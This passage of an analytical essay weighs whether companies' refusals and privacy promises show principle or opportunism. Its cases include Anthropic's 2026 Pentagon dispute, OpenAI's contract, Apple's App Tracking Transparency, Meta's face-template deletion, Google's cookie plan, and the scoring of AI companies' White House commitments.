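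Amodei listed the threats in his statement, so he knew about them when he refused. But he could reasonably hope that the courts would stop Hegseth. Three days after Hegseth announced the designation, Endrias and Rozenshtein (2026) called it "a show of force that will not stick" in *Pentagon’s Anthropic Designation Won’t Survive First Contact with Legal System*. Rozenshtein later filed a brief on Anthropic's side, but other legal experts told the Washington Post much the same.

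The *forgone profit* depends heavily on the odds of a designation. Suppose the contract would have earned Anthropic $50 million in profit, and a designation in full force would have cost it $2 billion. If Amodei saw a 10% chance of such a designation, the expected loss from refusing was $250 million, five times the profit from the contract. At 50%, it was $1.05 billion, or 21 times the profit.

Giving in would also have harmed Anthropic. O'Brien pointed out that the company might lose the trust of researchers who had joined because of its promises. Amodei had published a long essay in January calling for firm limits on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons, so he would have had to retreat publicly. Investors valued Anthropic at hundreds of billions of dollars, so an opportunist that expected surrender to reduce that value by 1% would have feared losing billions. The designation might have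 done as much damage or more. Outsiders can't estimate such small percentages, so we can't tell from the size of the threat alone whether an opportunist would have refused.

Anthropic's earlier behaviour helps distinguish principle from reputation management. The company had maintained the same two bans since it began supplying the Pentagon, and Amodei was defending them in private emails in December, before newspapers began covering the negotiations, when Anthropic had much less public credit to gain. But it was also risking less, because Hegseth had not yet threatened anything worse than the loss of a contract. The dispute was also already partly public, since Semafor had reported in the autumn that Anthropic's objections to surveillance uses were annoying the White House.

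### The surge in downloads

Claude became the most downloaded iPhone app in the United States on Saturday 28 February, the day after the deadline. By Monday it led across all phone systems, according to the research firm Sensor Tower. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott*, reported that the number of free users had risen by more than 60% since the start of the year and that daily sign-ups had quadrupled, but Semafor's *Downloads of Anthropic’s Claude surge after Pentagon spat* (2026) reported that daily sign-ups had tripled since November.

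Both periods began well before the refusal, so neither figure isolates its effect. Claude had been 42nd in Apple's App Store until Anthropic advertised during the Super Bowl in early February, and had stayed in the top ten since. Free users also use computing power without bringing in subscription revenue. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* called the long-term effect on the business unclear.

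Much of the surge came from anger at OpenAI. People posted guides to deleting ChatGPT accounts and moving to Claude, and one-star reviews of ChatGPT rose by 775% in a day. Anthropic knew that the Pentagon was talking to its rivals, but it could hardly have expected OpenAI to sign within hours and face a boycott. Most of the surge therefore shouldn't count against Anthropic's sincerity.

The actual losses are also a poor guide to what Anthropic expected. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about the designation, and one partner switched to another company's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. But on 26 March a federal judge suspended the measures, which limited the damage. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that the designation has cost it billions in lost business,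 but the court's August order mentions billions only as a loss the company feared. Anthropic was suing over its losses, so it had a reason to make them sound large.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that the company told prospective shareholders in October that the dispute was a risk to its business. The filing is evidence that the dispute was still a burden eight months later, though companies must disclose such risks.

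### Principle, branding and the law

Pentagon officials said at the time that Anthropic was managing its image. Hegseth called the refusal "corporate virtue-signaling". Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, wrote in a memo that Anthropic was exploiting them for public relations.

The refusal suited Anthropic, which markets itself as more careful than its rivals. Semafor's technology editor wrote that the company could benefit from being remembered as "a principled and moral actor". He added that existing laws and safeguards would have addressed its concerns anyway. If he was right, the bans protected nobody, and Anthropic most likely fought for them for the publicity.

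But the Pentagon's behaviour is odd on that view. Its spokesman said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement. A ban on things it had no wish to do would have restricted it little. The Pentagon's reply is that no supplier should be able to veto military decisions, whatever the subject. An elected government can sincerely believe that, and the Pentagon was prepared to act on the belief even though that meant removing what Jack Shanahan, a retired general who used to run its AI centre, called the most widely deployed AI system in the US military.

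Amodei's example of purchased data is also a good answer to the claim that the law already covered the problem, because buying the records is legal. A person who described the talks to the Washington Post said Michael was on the phone asking Anthropic to allow analysis of some bulk data on Americans when Hegseth announced the designation. If that account is accurate, the dispute was about something the Pentagon wanted to do.

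A company that cared only about its image could have signed a vague clause, announced that the Pentagon had accepted its principles, and kept both the contract and most of the credit. Jeremy Lewin, a State Department official, said that OpenAI had accepted a compromise that Anthropic "was offered, and rejected". Anthropic had rejected language that it said would let the Pentagon disregard the safeguards "at will". Insisting on the exact wording makes more sense for a company that cares what happens under the contract. It could also appeal to a company that wants to look stricter than its rivals, although Anthropic would have been risking billions to do so.

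The autonomous weapons ban is weaker evidence of principle than the surveillance ban, because a supplier has ordinary business reasons to keep an unreliable product out of a use where its mistakes kill people. Missy Cummings, a former Navy pilot who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, agreed that chatbots are unfit for weapons but blamed Anthropic for years of hype about what they could do. She said of Amodei that "he caused this mess", according to *Pentagon dispute bolsters Anthropic reputation but raises questions about AI readiness*, an Associated Press report in The Philadelphia Inquirer. Her criticism could be correct even if the refusal was sincere.

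### What Anthropic continued to allow

Anthropic did not object to military work in general. Amodei's statement lists intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations among the uses of Claude, and he called partially autonomous weapons, like those used in Ukraine, vital to defending democracy. He also supported lawful foreign intelligence, so the surveillance ban protects Americans but not most of the world's population. When Claude's possible role in the capture of Venezuela's president caused friction in January, Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to it.

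A narrow ban is weaker evidence of sacrifice than a broad one because it loses less business. However, a company that objects to two uses has no reason to refuse the rest, and refusing all military work would have contradicted Amodei's stated belief that democracies need AI to defend themselves. A better test than the ban's breadth is whether it excluded anything a customer wanted to buy, and the Pentagon's reaction suggests that this ban did.

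The words in a ban also need definitions. Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026) suggested that the whole dispute might be about what each side meant by "autonomous" and "surveillance". The bans may not have been absolute. Michael testified that Anthropic's leaders had said in December that the Pentagon could call them in real time to ask for an exception. By his account, Anthropic wanted to decide case by case, which is closer to the veto the Pentagon complained about than to a fixed rule.

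Anthropic had no way to enforce the bans. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that, after delivering Claude, the company could not see how the military used the model or shut it down. The clause Anthropic was defending therefore depended on the Pentagon's honesty. Such a clause can still matter, because officials, lawyers and whistleblowers can cite it, but it protects people less than Anthropic's supporters may have assumed.

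### Why the court rulings don't settle the motive

On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, had denied the company a fair hearing, and had gone beyond what the supply chain statute allows. She wrote that the Pentagon could choose another supplier but could not impose penalties this broad.

Lin reached her view of the government's motives by comparing its words with its conduct. Hegseth had proposed declaring Claude essential to national security days before he declared its maker a threat. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Officials who feared sabotage would not have behaved this way.

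She did not need to examine Anthropic's motives as carefully, because the First Amendment protects a company's criticism of the government whether the company is worried about surveillance or wants to sell subscriptions. Some of her findings do support the view that Anthropic acted on principle. The bans were two years old and the private negotiations had been respectful, so it is unlikely that Anthropic invented the quarrel for publicity.

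Anthropic then lost a parallel case. Hegseth had also designated it under a broader law from 2018, and on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld that designation two to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) quotes the majority, which said it had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why". That test excludes motive, so the loss is not evidence about whether Anthropic's motives were good or bad, and neither was the win in August.

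Both rulings remained in force after the September decision, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case it lost. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the court will probably rehear it, because it has reversed several decisions of this kind since 2018.

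The outcome will change how outsiders should read the next refusal. Karen Henderson, the dissenting judge, warned that whichever company replaces Anthropic will have to agree to the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. Amodei could hope the label would not last. If it does last, a company that refuses later will know it is probably giving up the business for good, so its refusal will be stronger evidence of principle.

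### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI signed a contract that lets the Pentagon use its models for "all lawful purposes", and says it got better protection than Anthropic had. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three prohibited uses of the company's technology: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores.

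OpenAI relies on more than the contract to enforce these limits. It runs the models in its own cloud rather than on devices in the field, where a weapon would need them. It also controls the software that screens requests and places engineers with security clearance alongside the military's users. If the Pentagon breaks the terms, OpenAI can end the contract. Anthropic had none of this technical control over the models it delivered, so someone who cares only about preventing misuse could reasonably prefer OpenAI's arrangement.

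The contract's wording is looser, though. It bars the models from independently directing autonomous weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", so the clause doesn't apply where none of them requires it. OpenAI says the contract refers to the laws and policies as they stood when it signed, and that later changes cannot weaken it. But even the existing policy allows autonomous weapons under certain conditions. In practice, OpenAI depends on the cloud restriction to keep its models out of such weapons.

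On 2 March, three days after announcing the deal, OpenAI published an additional clause that bars the Pentagon from deliberately monitoring Americans, including by buying commercial data about them, which was the example Amodei had given when he refused. OpenAI said it wanted to make its principles as clear as possible and that the Pentagon had shared them all along. Still, the addition weakens the argument that existing law already addressed the problem. The Pentagon also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a separate agreement to use the models.

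Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted that the company had rushed and that the deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy". The amendment came after a weekend of cancelled accounts, so public pressure probably contributed to it, though OpenAI may also have wanted the clause and used the outcry to get it.

Some of OpenAI's conduct is hard to explain as opportunism. It told the government that Anthropic should not be designated a supply chain risk, and asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company. Supporting a rival in words takes little effort, but a company that only wanted the rival's business would have had no reason to do it. OpenAI also says it had stayed out of classified work until then because its safeguards were not ready. If internal documents confirm this, it had been turning down business without getting any publicity.

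Amodei told his staff that OpenAI's safeguards were "safety theater". He was describing a competitor that had just taken his customer, so his opinion deserves the same caution as OpenAI's claim to have more guardrails than Anthropic. An independent test of how well the screening software works would be better evidence than either claim.

### Four earlier refusals

Refusals are easier to judge when compared by how much business each company gave up, who wanted it to refuse, how narrow the prohibition was and how long it lasted. Google's withdrawal from a military project in 2018 and three limits on facial recognition in 2020 differ on all four.

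| Company | Business at stake | Who pressed for the refusal | What it ruled out | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2018 | About $15 million at first, possibly $250 million a year | Its own staff | AI for weapons | It removed the pledge in February 2025 |
| IBM, June 2020 | A minor product line | Campaigners and researchers | General-purpose facial recognition software | In 2023 it took a British government contract that included face matching |
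| Amazon, June 2020 | A product that police were using, for small fees | Campaigners, researchers, some staff and shareholders | Police use of its face recognition for one year | It extended the ban indefinitely in 2021 |
| Microsoft, June 2020 | Future sales only | Campaigners and researchers | Sales to US police until a national law regulates them | In 2024 it barred US police from using its OpenAI service for facial recognition |

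Google was working on Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. Thousands of employees signed a protest letter and some resigned. In June 2018 Google said it would finish the contract but not renew it, and published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons. It said it would keep working with the military in other areas. The figures in the table come from leaked emails, and even the larger one was about 0.2% of the company's revenue that year. Losing a few hundred good engineers could easily have cost more, so an opportunistic company would probably have made the same choice.

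Later that year Google also dropped out of the bidding for a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion. It said it could not be sure the work would fit its new principles, and that it lacked some of the security certifications the contract required. The second reason makes the withdrawal weaker evidence of principle, because Google may have had little chance of winning.

When Google removed the weapons pledge in February 2025, it argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together on national security. Its leaders may have changed their minds, as many people did after Russia invaded Ukraine. But the market for military AI had also grown, so keeping the pledge meant giving up more revenue, and after several rounds of layoffs the staff had less power to object. The pledge had lasted more than six years, long enough to affect what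 Google built. By 2026 Google had a contract to supply its AI models to the military.

Shanahan ran Project Maven when Google pulled out. O'Brien quotes him saying he was more sympathetic to Anthropic in 2026 than he had been to Google, and that Anthropic's people were "not trying to play cute here". He had good reason to resent companies that turn the military down, so his support carries more weight than that of Anthropic's usual allies.

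The three facial recognition announcements came within four days of one another, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd. Researchers had shown two years earlier that facial recognition systems made more mistakes with dark-skinned women, and Amazon had spent much of the time since disputing similar findings about its own product. By June 2020 the evidence had barely changed but public attention had grown, so concern for reputation explains the timing well.

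The amounts at stake were small. Microsoft said it was not selling the technology to US police departments, so it gave up only possible future sales. Amazon had police customers, but one of the best known, a sheriff's office in Oregon, reportedly paid about $7 a month for its searches. Specialist firms such as Clearview AI kept selling to the police. Unlike Meta, which deleted its users' face data, none of the three companies had to destroy anything it already held.

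Amazon made the weakest promise, a one-year pause that looked like a way to wait out the protests. But it extended the ban in 2021, when the press had mostly moved on and the company could have let it lapse with little fuss. The extension is better evidence of principle than the original announcement, even if Amazon gave up little by making it. IBM's promise sounded the broadest, but it applied only to "general-purpose" face matching, and the company's British contract showed how much that excluded. IBM said the contract was consistent with its pledge.

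A company can also lift a prohibition for principled reasons. Amodei objects to fully autonomous weapons mainly because models are unreliable, and models are improving quickly, so Anthropic may one day lift that ban consistently with its original reasoning. If it does, an assessor should ask for test results from before the decision showing that models had become reliable enough. If Anthropic can't produce any and has just won a large contract, the contract is the more likely explanation.

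## Reading restrictions on data

Promises about data are harder to check than a company's decision to close its shops in a country, which outsiders can see, or to refuse a customer's terms, which the customer may complain about in public. If an AI company says it deletes conversations after 30 days, its users cannot look at its servers to confirm this and are unlikely to notice if it breaks its word.

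A restriction on data can also make money for the company that imposes it. The owner of a phone operating system or web browser can stop other companies from collecting users' information while continuing to collect it itself. Users may get more privacy even though the owner has given up nothing.

### What to ask about a data promise

An assessor should first find out whose use of data the promise restricts. A company that deletes its own records restricts itself, while one that tightens its app store's rules mostly restricts the businesses that sell through the store.

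It also matters who loses revenue. Suppose a new rule costs a company $50 million in advertising revenue but brings it $200 million of its rivals' business, nearly all of it profit. The rule then raises the company's profit by about $150 million, so an opportunistic company would adopt it even if nobody admired the decision.

The default setting also matters, because many people never change it. Suppose 80% of users leave a setting as they find it and the rest split evenly between on and off. The company gets data from 90% of users if the setting starts on and from 10% if it starts off. Either way, it can truthfully say that users had a choice.

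The hardest question is often whether anyone can verify deletion. Everalbum, a photo storage company, told users it would delete their pictures if they deactivated their accounts, but kept them. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made it delete the pictures and also the face recognition models it had built with them, since deleting data does not remove what a model has already learned from it. Users of a chatbot can run a crude test by putting an invented phrase in a private conversation and seeing whether a later model can complete it. If it can, the company probably trained on the conversation, but a failure proves little because models don't memorise most of their training data. Only someone with access to the company's storage, backups and training records can confirm that the data has gone.

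An assessor should check whether a law or lawsuit was already forcing the change, and give credit only for what went beyond it. The law can also prevent a company from keeping a privacy promise, whatever its motives. In 2025, a US court hearing a copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, so for several months the company could not fully keep its usual promise.

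### Apple's App Tracking Transparency

In April 2021 Apple introduced App Tracking Transparency, or ATT, on iPhones and iPads. Until then, apps could by default read an advertising identifier, a code that let companies recognise the same device in different apps. If someone saw a shoe advertisement on Facebook and bought the shoes in the maker's app, the maker could report the purchase with the identifier, and Facebook could match it to the advertisement. Under ATT, an app must ask the user's permission to read the identifier. PPC Land's *Apple faces four month deadline to redesign ATT prompt in Germany* (2026) cites estimates that 11% to 15% of users agreed at first, and 38% by the start of 2026.

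Other companies lost a great deal. In February 2022 Meta's finance chief, Dave Wehner, told investors that Apple's changes would cost Meta about $10 billion that year, according to a transcript published by the US Department of Justice (2023). That was more than 8% of Meta's 2021 revenue. Meta was also losing users' time to TikTok and had a reason to blame Apple for its slowing growth, but independent research also found harm to Meta's advertising. Aridor, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Impact of Privacy Regulation on E-Commerce Firms*, found that click-through rates fell by 37% for the Meta advertisements that depended most on outside data. Online shops that relied heavily on Meta lost between 8% and 40% of their revenue compared with less dependent shops, depending on the estimation method, and small shops bore most of the loss. In an earlier draft, Aridor and colleagues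 (2024) traced the decline mainly to fewer orders from new customers.

Advertising technology firms had also predicted substantial harm to the app market. *Did Apple's App Tracking Transparency Framework Harm the App Ecosystem?* (Cheyre, Leyden and colleagues, 2023) found that fewer new apps appeared at first but that numbers soon recovered.

Apple's advertising business, which sells places at the top of App Store search results, grew quickly. The Irish Times' *Apple’s privacy changes create windfall for its own advertising business* reported an estimate by the analytics firm Branch that Apple's share of ad-driven iPhone downloads had risen from 17% to 58% in a year. The analyst Eric Seufert said in KQED's *How Apple's Privacy Protections Can Benefit Its Bottom Line in Surprising Ways* that this might be a slight overestimate. Part of the rise may reflect how downloads are measured, since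 ATT made it harder to trace them to rivals' advertisements. But the business has kept growing. Alliance Digitale, GESTE, SRI and UDECAM (2026), French trade associations that oppose ATT in its present form, say Apple has told the European Commission that its advertising service now exceeds the size thresholds in the EU's rules for dominant platforms.

Tim Cook, as chief executive, told investors that Apple wanted to give users control over their privacy and had "no other motivation". Advertising revenue is unlikely to have been the main motive, because analysts expected it to be $5 billion in 2021, between 1% and 2% of Apple's total revenue. A reputation for privacy that helps to sell iPhones could be worth much more, and Apple told the German competition authority that App Tracking Transparency helps to position it as a provider of strong data protection.

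A principled Apple and an opportunistic one would therefore both have introduced ATT, but they would have treated Apple's own advertising differently. The principled company would have asked users about its advertising as plainly as it made other companies ask about theirs, while the opportunistic one would have made other companies' requests easy to refuse and its own easy to accept.

France's competition regulator, the Autorité de la concurrence, fined Apple €150 million in March 2025 over App Tracking Transparency (ATT). The regulator's *Targeted advertising* explains that it objected to ATT's design, not its purpose. Apple's prompt did not satisfy French privacy law, so apps had to ask for consent again, and users had to agree to tracking twice but could refuse it once. The French privacy regulator said that marginal changes to ATT would fix this and protect users just as well. It also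 fined Apple separately for not asking for consent in its own apps until its next major software release, iOS 15. Apple has appealed the competition fine, and according to *Apple fined €150M over App Tracking Transparency*, the court had not ruled on the merits by April 2026.

The German authority compared Apple's prompt for other companies' apps, which used the word "tracking" and showed a warning hand, with the prompt for Apple's own advertising, which referred to personalisation. *App Tracking Transparency Changes in Germany* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the writer Nick Heer, who noticed that Apple put the refusal button at the top of the first prompt and at the bottom of the second. In August 2026 Apple agreed to remove the warning hand and the word "tracking" and to make the two prompts more alike. The authority imposed no fine and did not find that Apple had broken the law. According to Reuters'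 *Apple to change app data consent rules, German regulator says*, Apple maintained that the old prompt was clear and effective.

Wehner raised another inconsistency. Apple did not require browsers to show the prompt, and he argued that this let Google's search advertisements use far more outside data than Meta's could. Apple receives billions of dollars a year from Google's search advertising. However, Wehner spoke for Meta, which competes with both companies, and Apple's browser has other defences against tracking.

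Apple can reasonably say that tracking people across many companies' apps is more intrusive than using what they do in Apple's own store. That would justify wording the two requests differently, but it doesn't explain why the button for refusing moved.

Apple's critics had money at stake too, since associations of advertisers and publishers brought the French and German complaints. Reuter (2026), in *Kartellamt verpflichtet Apple zu manipulativem Design*, argued that ATT had warned users quite well and that the German settlement waters it down. German data protection authorities also viewed ATT favourably. It is less clear how much ATT reduced tracking, because *The PET Paradox* (2024) cites research showing that developers found ways around it. ATT may well have been good for iPhone users, but it is poor evidence that Apple would give up its own revenue for their privacy.

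### Facebook's face templates

In November 2021 Meta said it would shut down Facebook's face recognition system and delete more than a billion templates, the numerical descriptions of faces that it compared with new photos. Pesenti (2021), in *An Update On Our Use of Face Recognition*, cited growing public concern and the lack of clear rules. Facebook had switched the feature on by default when it launched in 2010 and did not make it opt-in until 2019, according to TechRadar's *Facebook is ending face recognition, will delete all user data*. By the end, more than a third of Facebook's daily users had opted in.

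Unlike ATT, this restriction fell on the company that announced it. But Meta probably lost little revenue, since it didn't charge for face recognition. Keeping the feature had also become expensive. Earlier that year a judge had approved a $650 million settlement of a class action under an Illinois law that requires consent before a company collects face data. Texas sued a few months after the shutdown and later settled for $1.4 billion. Meta also badly needed good news. The Record's *Facebook to drop Face Recognition* noted that the company had changed its name from Facebook the month before, while newspapers were reporting on leaked documents about the harm its products did.

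An opportunistic company facing those lawsuits would also have closed the system. Meta's worldwide deletion went beyond Illinois law, which did not require it to delete the templates of people elsewhere who had opted in. But a company that expected more states to sue would have had good reason not to hold a billion face templates. The decision also came when public criticism was at its height, as did the limits that other companies had put on selling face recognition to the police the year before.

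The deletion was also partly reversible, because users' photos stayed on Facebook and Meta could compute new templates from them. A company that objected on principle to identifying people on a large scale would have let an outsider confirm the deletion and never resumed the practice, whereas an opportunist would have waited for the lawsuits to end and then resumed it.

Meta later returned to face recognition, but for narrower purposes. In 2024 it began testing the technology to catch fraudulent advertisements that use celebrities' faces and to let people back into locked accounts. It had never promised to give up such uses. Bryant reported in *Facebook to close its facial recognition system* that Pesenti described a move towards "narrower forms of personal authentication" at the time of the closure. The later tests are consistent with that, so they don't show bad faith. They don't show much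 principle either, because fighting fraud is good for business. Refusing to sell a profitable product that identifies strangers, in a place where the law allowed it, would be much better evidence of principle.

### Google's promise to remove third-party cookies

Third-party cookies are small files that let an advertising company recognise the same browser on many different websites. CPO Magazine's *Google Seemingly Surrenders on Third Party Cookies* reports that when Google announced its Privacy Sandbox project in 2019, its stated goal was to eventually get rid of them. Google would develop other ways to target advertisements while revealing less about individuals. In July 2024 it dropped the plan to remove the cookies and considered asking users of Chrome, its browser, to choose whether to allow them. In April 2025 it decided against showing a separate prompt for that choice. Users can still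 block the cookies in Chrome's settings, and Chrome's private browsing mode blocks them by default.

In *Next steps for Privacy Sandbox and tracking protections in Chrome*, Chavez (2025) gave Google's reasons: publishers, developers, regulators and advertisers disagreed about the change, and both privacy technology and regulation had developed since 2019.

This promise was easier to verify than most, because anyone with Chrome could check whether it still accepted the cookies. It is harder to say who would have lost from it. Google earned money from advertisements that relied on cookies, but it also had its own data from search, YouTube and other services, which smaller rivals lacked. *The PET Paradox* argues that the replacement tools entrenched Google's role in online advertising. Britain's competition regulator had been supervising the project since 2022 because of similar concerns.

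Google has a better defence than a company usually has when it drops a promise, because regulators were involved. Constantinescu (2025), in *Google Backpedals on Third-Party Cookie Phaseout Amid Antitrust Pressure*, attributed the retreat to industry resistance and regulatory pressure. The timing fits, since France had fined Apple over a consent prompt only three weeks before Google gave up its own.

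But a principled Google could have offered users a neutral prompt and accepted the result, including for its own advertising. The French regulator had objected to unequal treatment and needless complexity, not to asking users what they wanted. An opportunist would have kept the goal while it earned goodwill and might discourage stricter laws, then dropped it before having to take the loss. Google's conduct looks more like the opportunist's, because it ended up with the default it had started with. That isn't conclusive, since the company also spent years building replacements, which would have been an expensive way to keep up appearances. Internal estimates of what the prompt would have cost Google and how regulators would have reacted would help settle the matter.

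### Anthropic and its users' conversations

Anthropic used to train on consumers' conversations with Claude only if they agreed. On 28 August 2025, it switched to training on new and resumed conversations unless the user turned the setting off. Wheeler (2025) recorded the change in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, written for Open Terms Archive, a project that tracks companies' terms.

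Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) gives two reasons for training on users' conversations. The data would improve Claude's coding, analysis and reasoning, and it would help safety systems detect harmful content with fewer false alarms. Anthropic would keep conversations for five years if the user allowed training and for 30 days, as before, if the user refused. The change did not apply to businesses, governments or educational institutions on commercial terms.

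The old policy had been better evidence of principle than ATT was, because it put Anthropic itself at a disadvantage. Anthropic went without the kind of data that OpenAI was already using to train its models unless ChatGPT users opted out. By the same reasoning, the reversal suggests that Anthropic had come to value the data more than its users' privacy. It is much weaker evidence of how the company values safety, which can conflict with privacy, as when staff or software search conversations for misuse.

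A principled company and an opportunist might both have wanted the data, but they would have asked for it differently. The principled company would have preselected neither answer and accepted more refusals, while the opportunist would have tried to get agreement from people who weren't paying attention. According to ICAI's *Anthropic’s Claude to Begin AI Training on User Chats by Default*, existing users saw a pop-up with a prominent "Accept" button and a smaller training switch that was already on. Anyone who pressed the button without reading further opted in. Anthropic's prompt therefore pushed people towards agreeing, whereas Apple's critics complained that its prompt pushed people towards refusing.

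Anthropic notified its users individually instead of quietly editing its privacy policy, and it excluded old conversations unless the user resumed them. Users can change their minds at any time, though they can't withdraw data that Anthropic has already used. An opportunist could have given users much less, but even an opportunist had reason to be open, because Anthropic sells itself on trust and a secret change would have been a serious scandal if discovered.

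The safety reason would be more convincing if Anthropic had separated it from the commercial one. It could have asked for conversations to improve its misuse detection and left them out of general training. Instead, one setting covered both uses, so users could not volunteer data for safety work alone. The exemption for business customers looks like an ordinary business decision, because companies have lawyers who read the terms and can move large accounts to a competitor.

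Users have no good way to confirm that Anthropic honours their choice to opt out of training. An outside auditor would have to take a sample of conversations from users who opted out, trace them through the company's systems, and check that none reached a training set. The auditor would also need to look at the exceptions, since Wheeler notes that Anthropic can still process some content from these users.

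### When a data restriction is informative

A data restriction is good evidence of principle when the company bears the loss itself, outsiders can verify the restriction, and no law or lawsuit required it. None of the four cases meets all three conditions.

| Restriction | Who bore the loss | Could outsiders verify it? | Was the law forcing it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's ATT | Mostly other companies | Partly: they could see the prompts but not all the tracking | No |
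| Meta's deletion of face templates | Meta, though probably not much | No | Partly, through lawsuits |
| Google's removal of cookies | Nobody, since Google did not carry it out | Yes | No, and competition regulators had concerns about it |
| Anthropic's policy before August 2025 | Anthropic | No | Not in general |

Verification matters most for AI companies, because nearly everything they do with data happens on their own servers. An unverifiable data promise fails Spence's test, because a sincere company gives up more by making it than an insincere one does. A principled company that promises not to train on private conversations loses that training data, while an opportunist can make the same promise, train on the conversations anyway, and face consequences only if somebody finds out.

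An audit makes it harder for an opportunistic company to fake a commitment, provided that the auditor can inspect storage and training records and publish what it finds. Apple accepted similar oversight in Germany to settle a competition case. An independent trustee will monitor the company for seven years and report to the regulator. An AI company would give outsiders much better evidence than any of these four companies has if it invited comparable scrutiny of its deletion and training records before any court or regulator asked, and gave up data that its rivals were still using.

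## Checking whether promises survive when they become expensive

An audit can catch a company breaking a promise only if the promise is specific enough to break. A company that says "We will publish the results of our tests for biological weapons risks before every release" breaks its promise the first time it releases a model without publishing them, whereas "We take safety seriously" is compatible with almost anything the company might do.

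An assessor should therefore turn each promise into *indicators*, which are yes-or-no questions about what the company did. The assessor should choose these questions, and decide what would count as a "no", before looking at the company's conduct, because knowing the answers could influence the choice. If the wording is vague, the assessor can start with the least demanding reading that an ordinary person would accept, so that a company that fails can't blame the wording.

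### Scoring the White House commitments of 2023

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored AI companies on eight voluntary commitments, which 15 companies made in 2023 and Apple joined in 2024. The companies committed to test models for dangers, share information about risks, protect model weights, reward outsiders who report flaws, mark AI-generated sound and images, report publicly on models, research risks to society, and use AI on society's greatest problems.

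Wang and colleagues split these into 30 indicators, each taken word for word from the commitments. A company got one point for an indicator if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described, and no points otherwise. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

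The average score was 52%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, although the detailed results also list Anthropic and Microsoft at 83%. Apple scored lowest with 13%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and a thief who copied them could run the model.

| Indicator | Companies that got the point, out of 16 |
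|---|---|
| Report what its models can do | 16 |
| Join a forum for sharing information | 16 |
| Share information with other companies | 7 |
| Share information with governments | 2 |
| Test for every kind of risk the commitments name | 2 |
| Empower its trust and safety teams | 2 |
| Support efforts to help citizens understand AI | 0 |

Every company had a reason to report what its models can do even without a promise, because such reporting is close to advertising. Testing for every named risk takes more work and doesn't help sell the model. But the amount of work can't explain the whole pattern, because helping citizens understand AI takes fairly little and no company got the point for it.

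The highest average, 92%, was for marking AI-generated sound and images. Many companies got those points automatically because they made no models that produce sound or images, so they could not have broken the promise. The seven companies that did make such models averaged 84%.

The scores measure what companies disclosed, which is not always what they did. Wang and colleagues chose this method partly out of fairness, since it let each company control its own score, but it can reward good publicity over good conduct. A company that guards its weights well but keeps the details secret gets the same zero as one that barely guards them. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything. Still, for each indicator on weight security, at least one company published enough to get the point, so the others could probably have disclosed more.

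Under this method, companies also get credit for good steps even when their other conduct conflicts with those steps. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child protection organisations, although encryption on its platform prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. OpenAI got the point for advancing safety research, although during the period studied it disbanded a safety team it had promised a fifth of its computing power.

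The scores also don't measure what the promises changed. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and those that signed that September averaged 43%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the July group's business was already closer to the commitments. If so, those companies earned some of their points for things they would have done anyway.

A total also doesn't show which promises a company kept. A company that kept 27 cheap promises and broke three expensive ones would score 90%, but an outsider interested in its principles would learn most from the three it broke.

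### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

When the law makes companies report their conduct, an assessor doesn't have to rely on what they choose to publish. King and Lenox (2000) used such reports in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* to study Responsible Care, a code that the main US chemical trade association adopted in 1989. The industry's reputation had collapsed after a series of accidents. The worst, at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people.

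Every member of the association had to adopt the code, which contained more than 100 management practices. It required companies to keep reducing their waste but didn't specify by how much. One of the association's board members called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Members assessed their own progress, and the association had never expelled anyone for falling short.

King and Lenox used the toxic emissions reports that US factories must file with the government. They covered 3,606 chemical facilities from 1987 to 1996, gave more weight to more poisonous chemicals, and compared each facility with others of similar size in the same line of business. Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to belong to the programme, as were larger and better-known ones.

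Members did not cut their pollution faster than other companies. In some of the analyses they improved more slowly, but that difference was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies. The evidence that membership brought no measurable benefit is therefore stronger than the evidence that it did harm.

Toxic emissions fell by nearly half across the industry over the period. A member could have truthfully advertised a large reduction and credited the code, and only a comparison with non-members would have shown that the code didn't deserve the credit. An AI company's report that it ran twice as many safety tests as last year needs the same comparison with companies that promised nothing.

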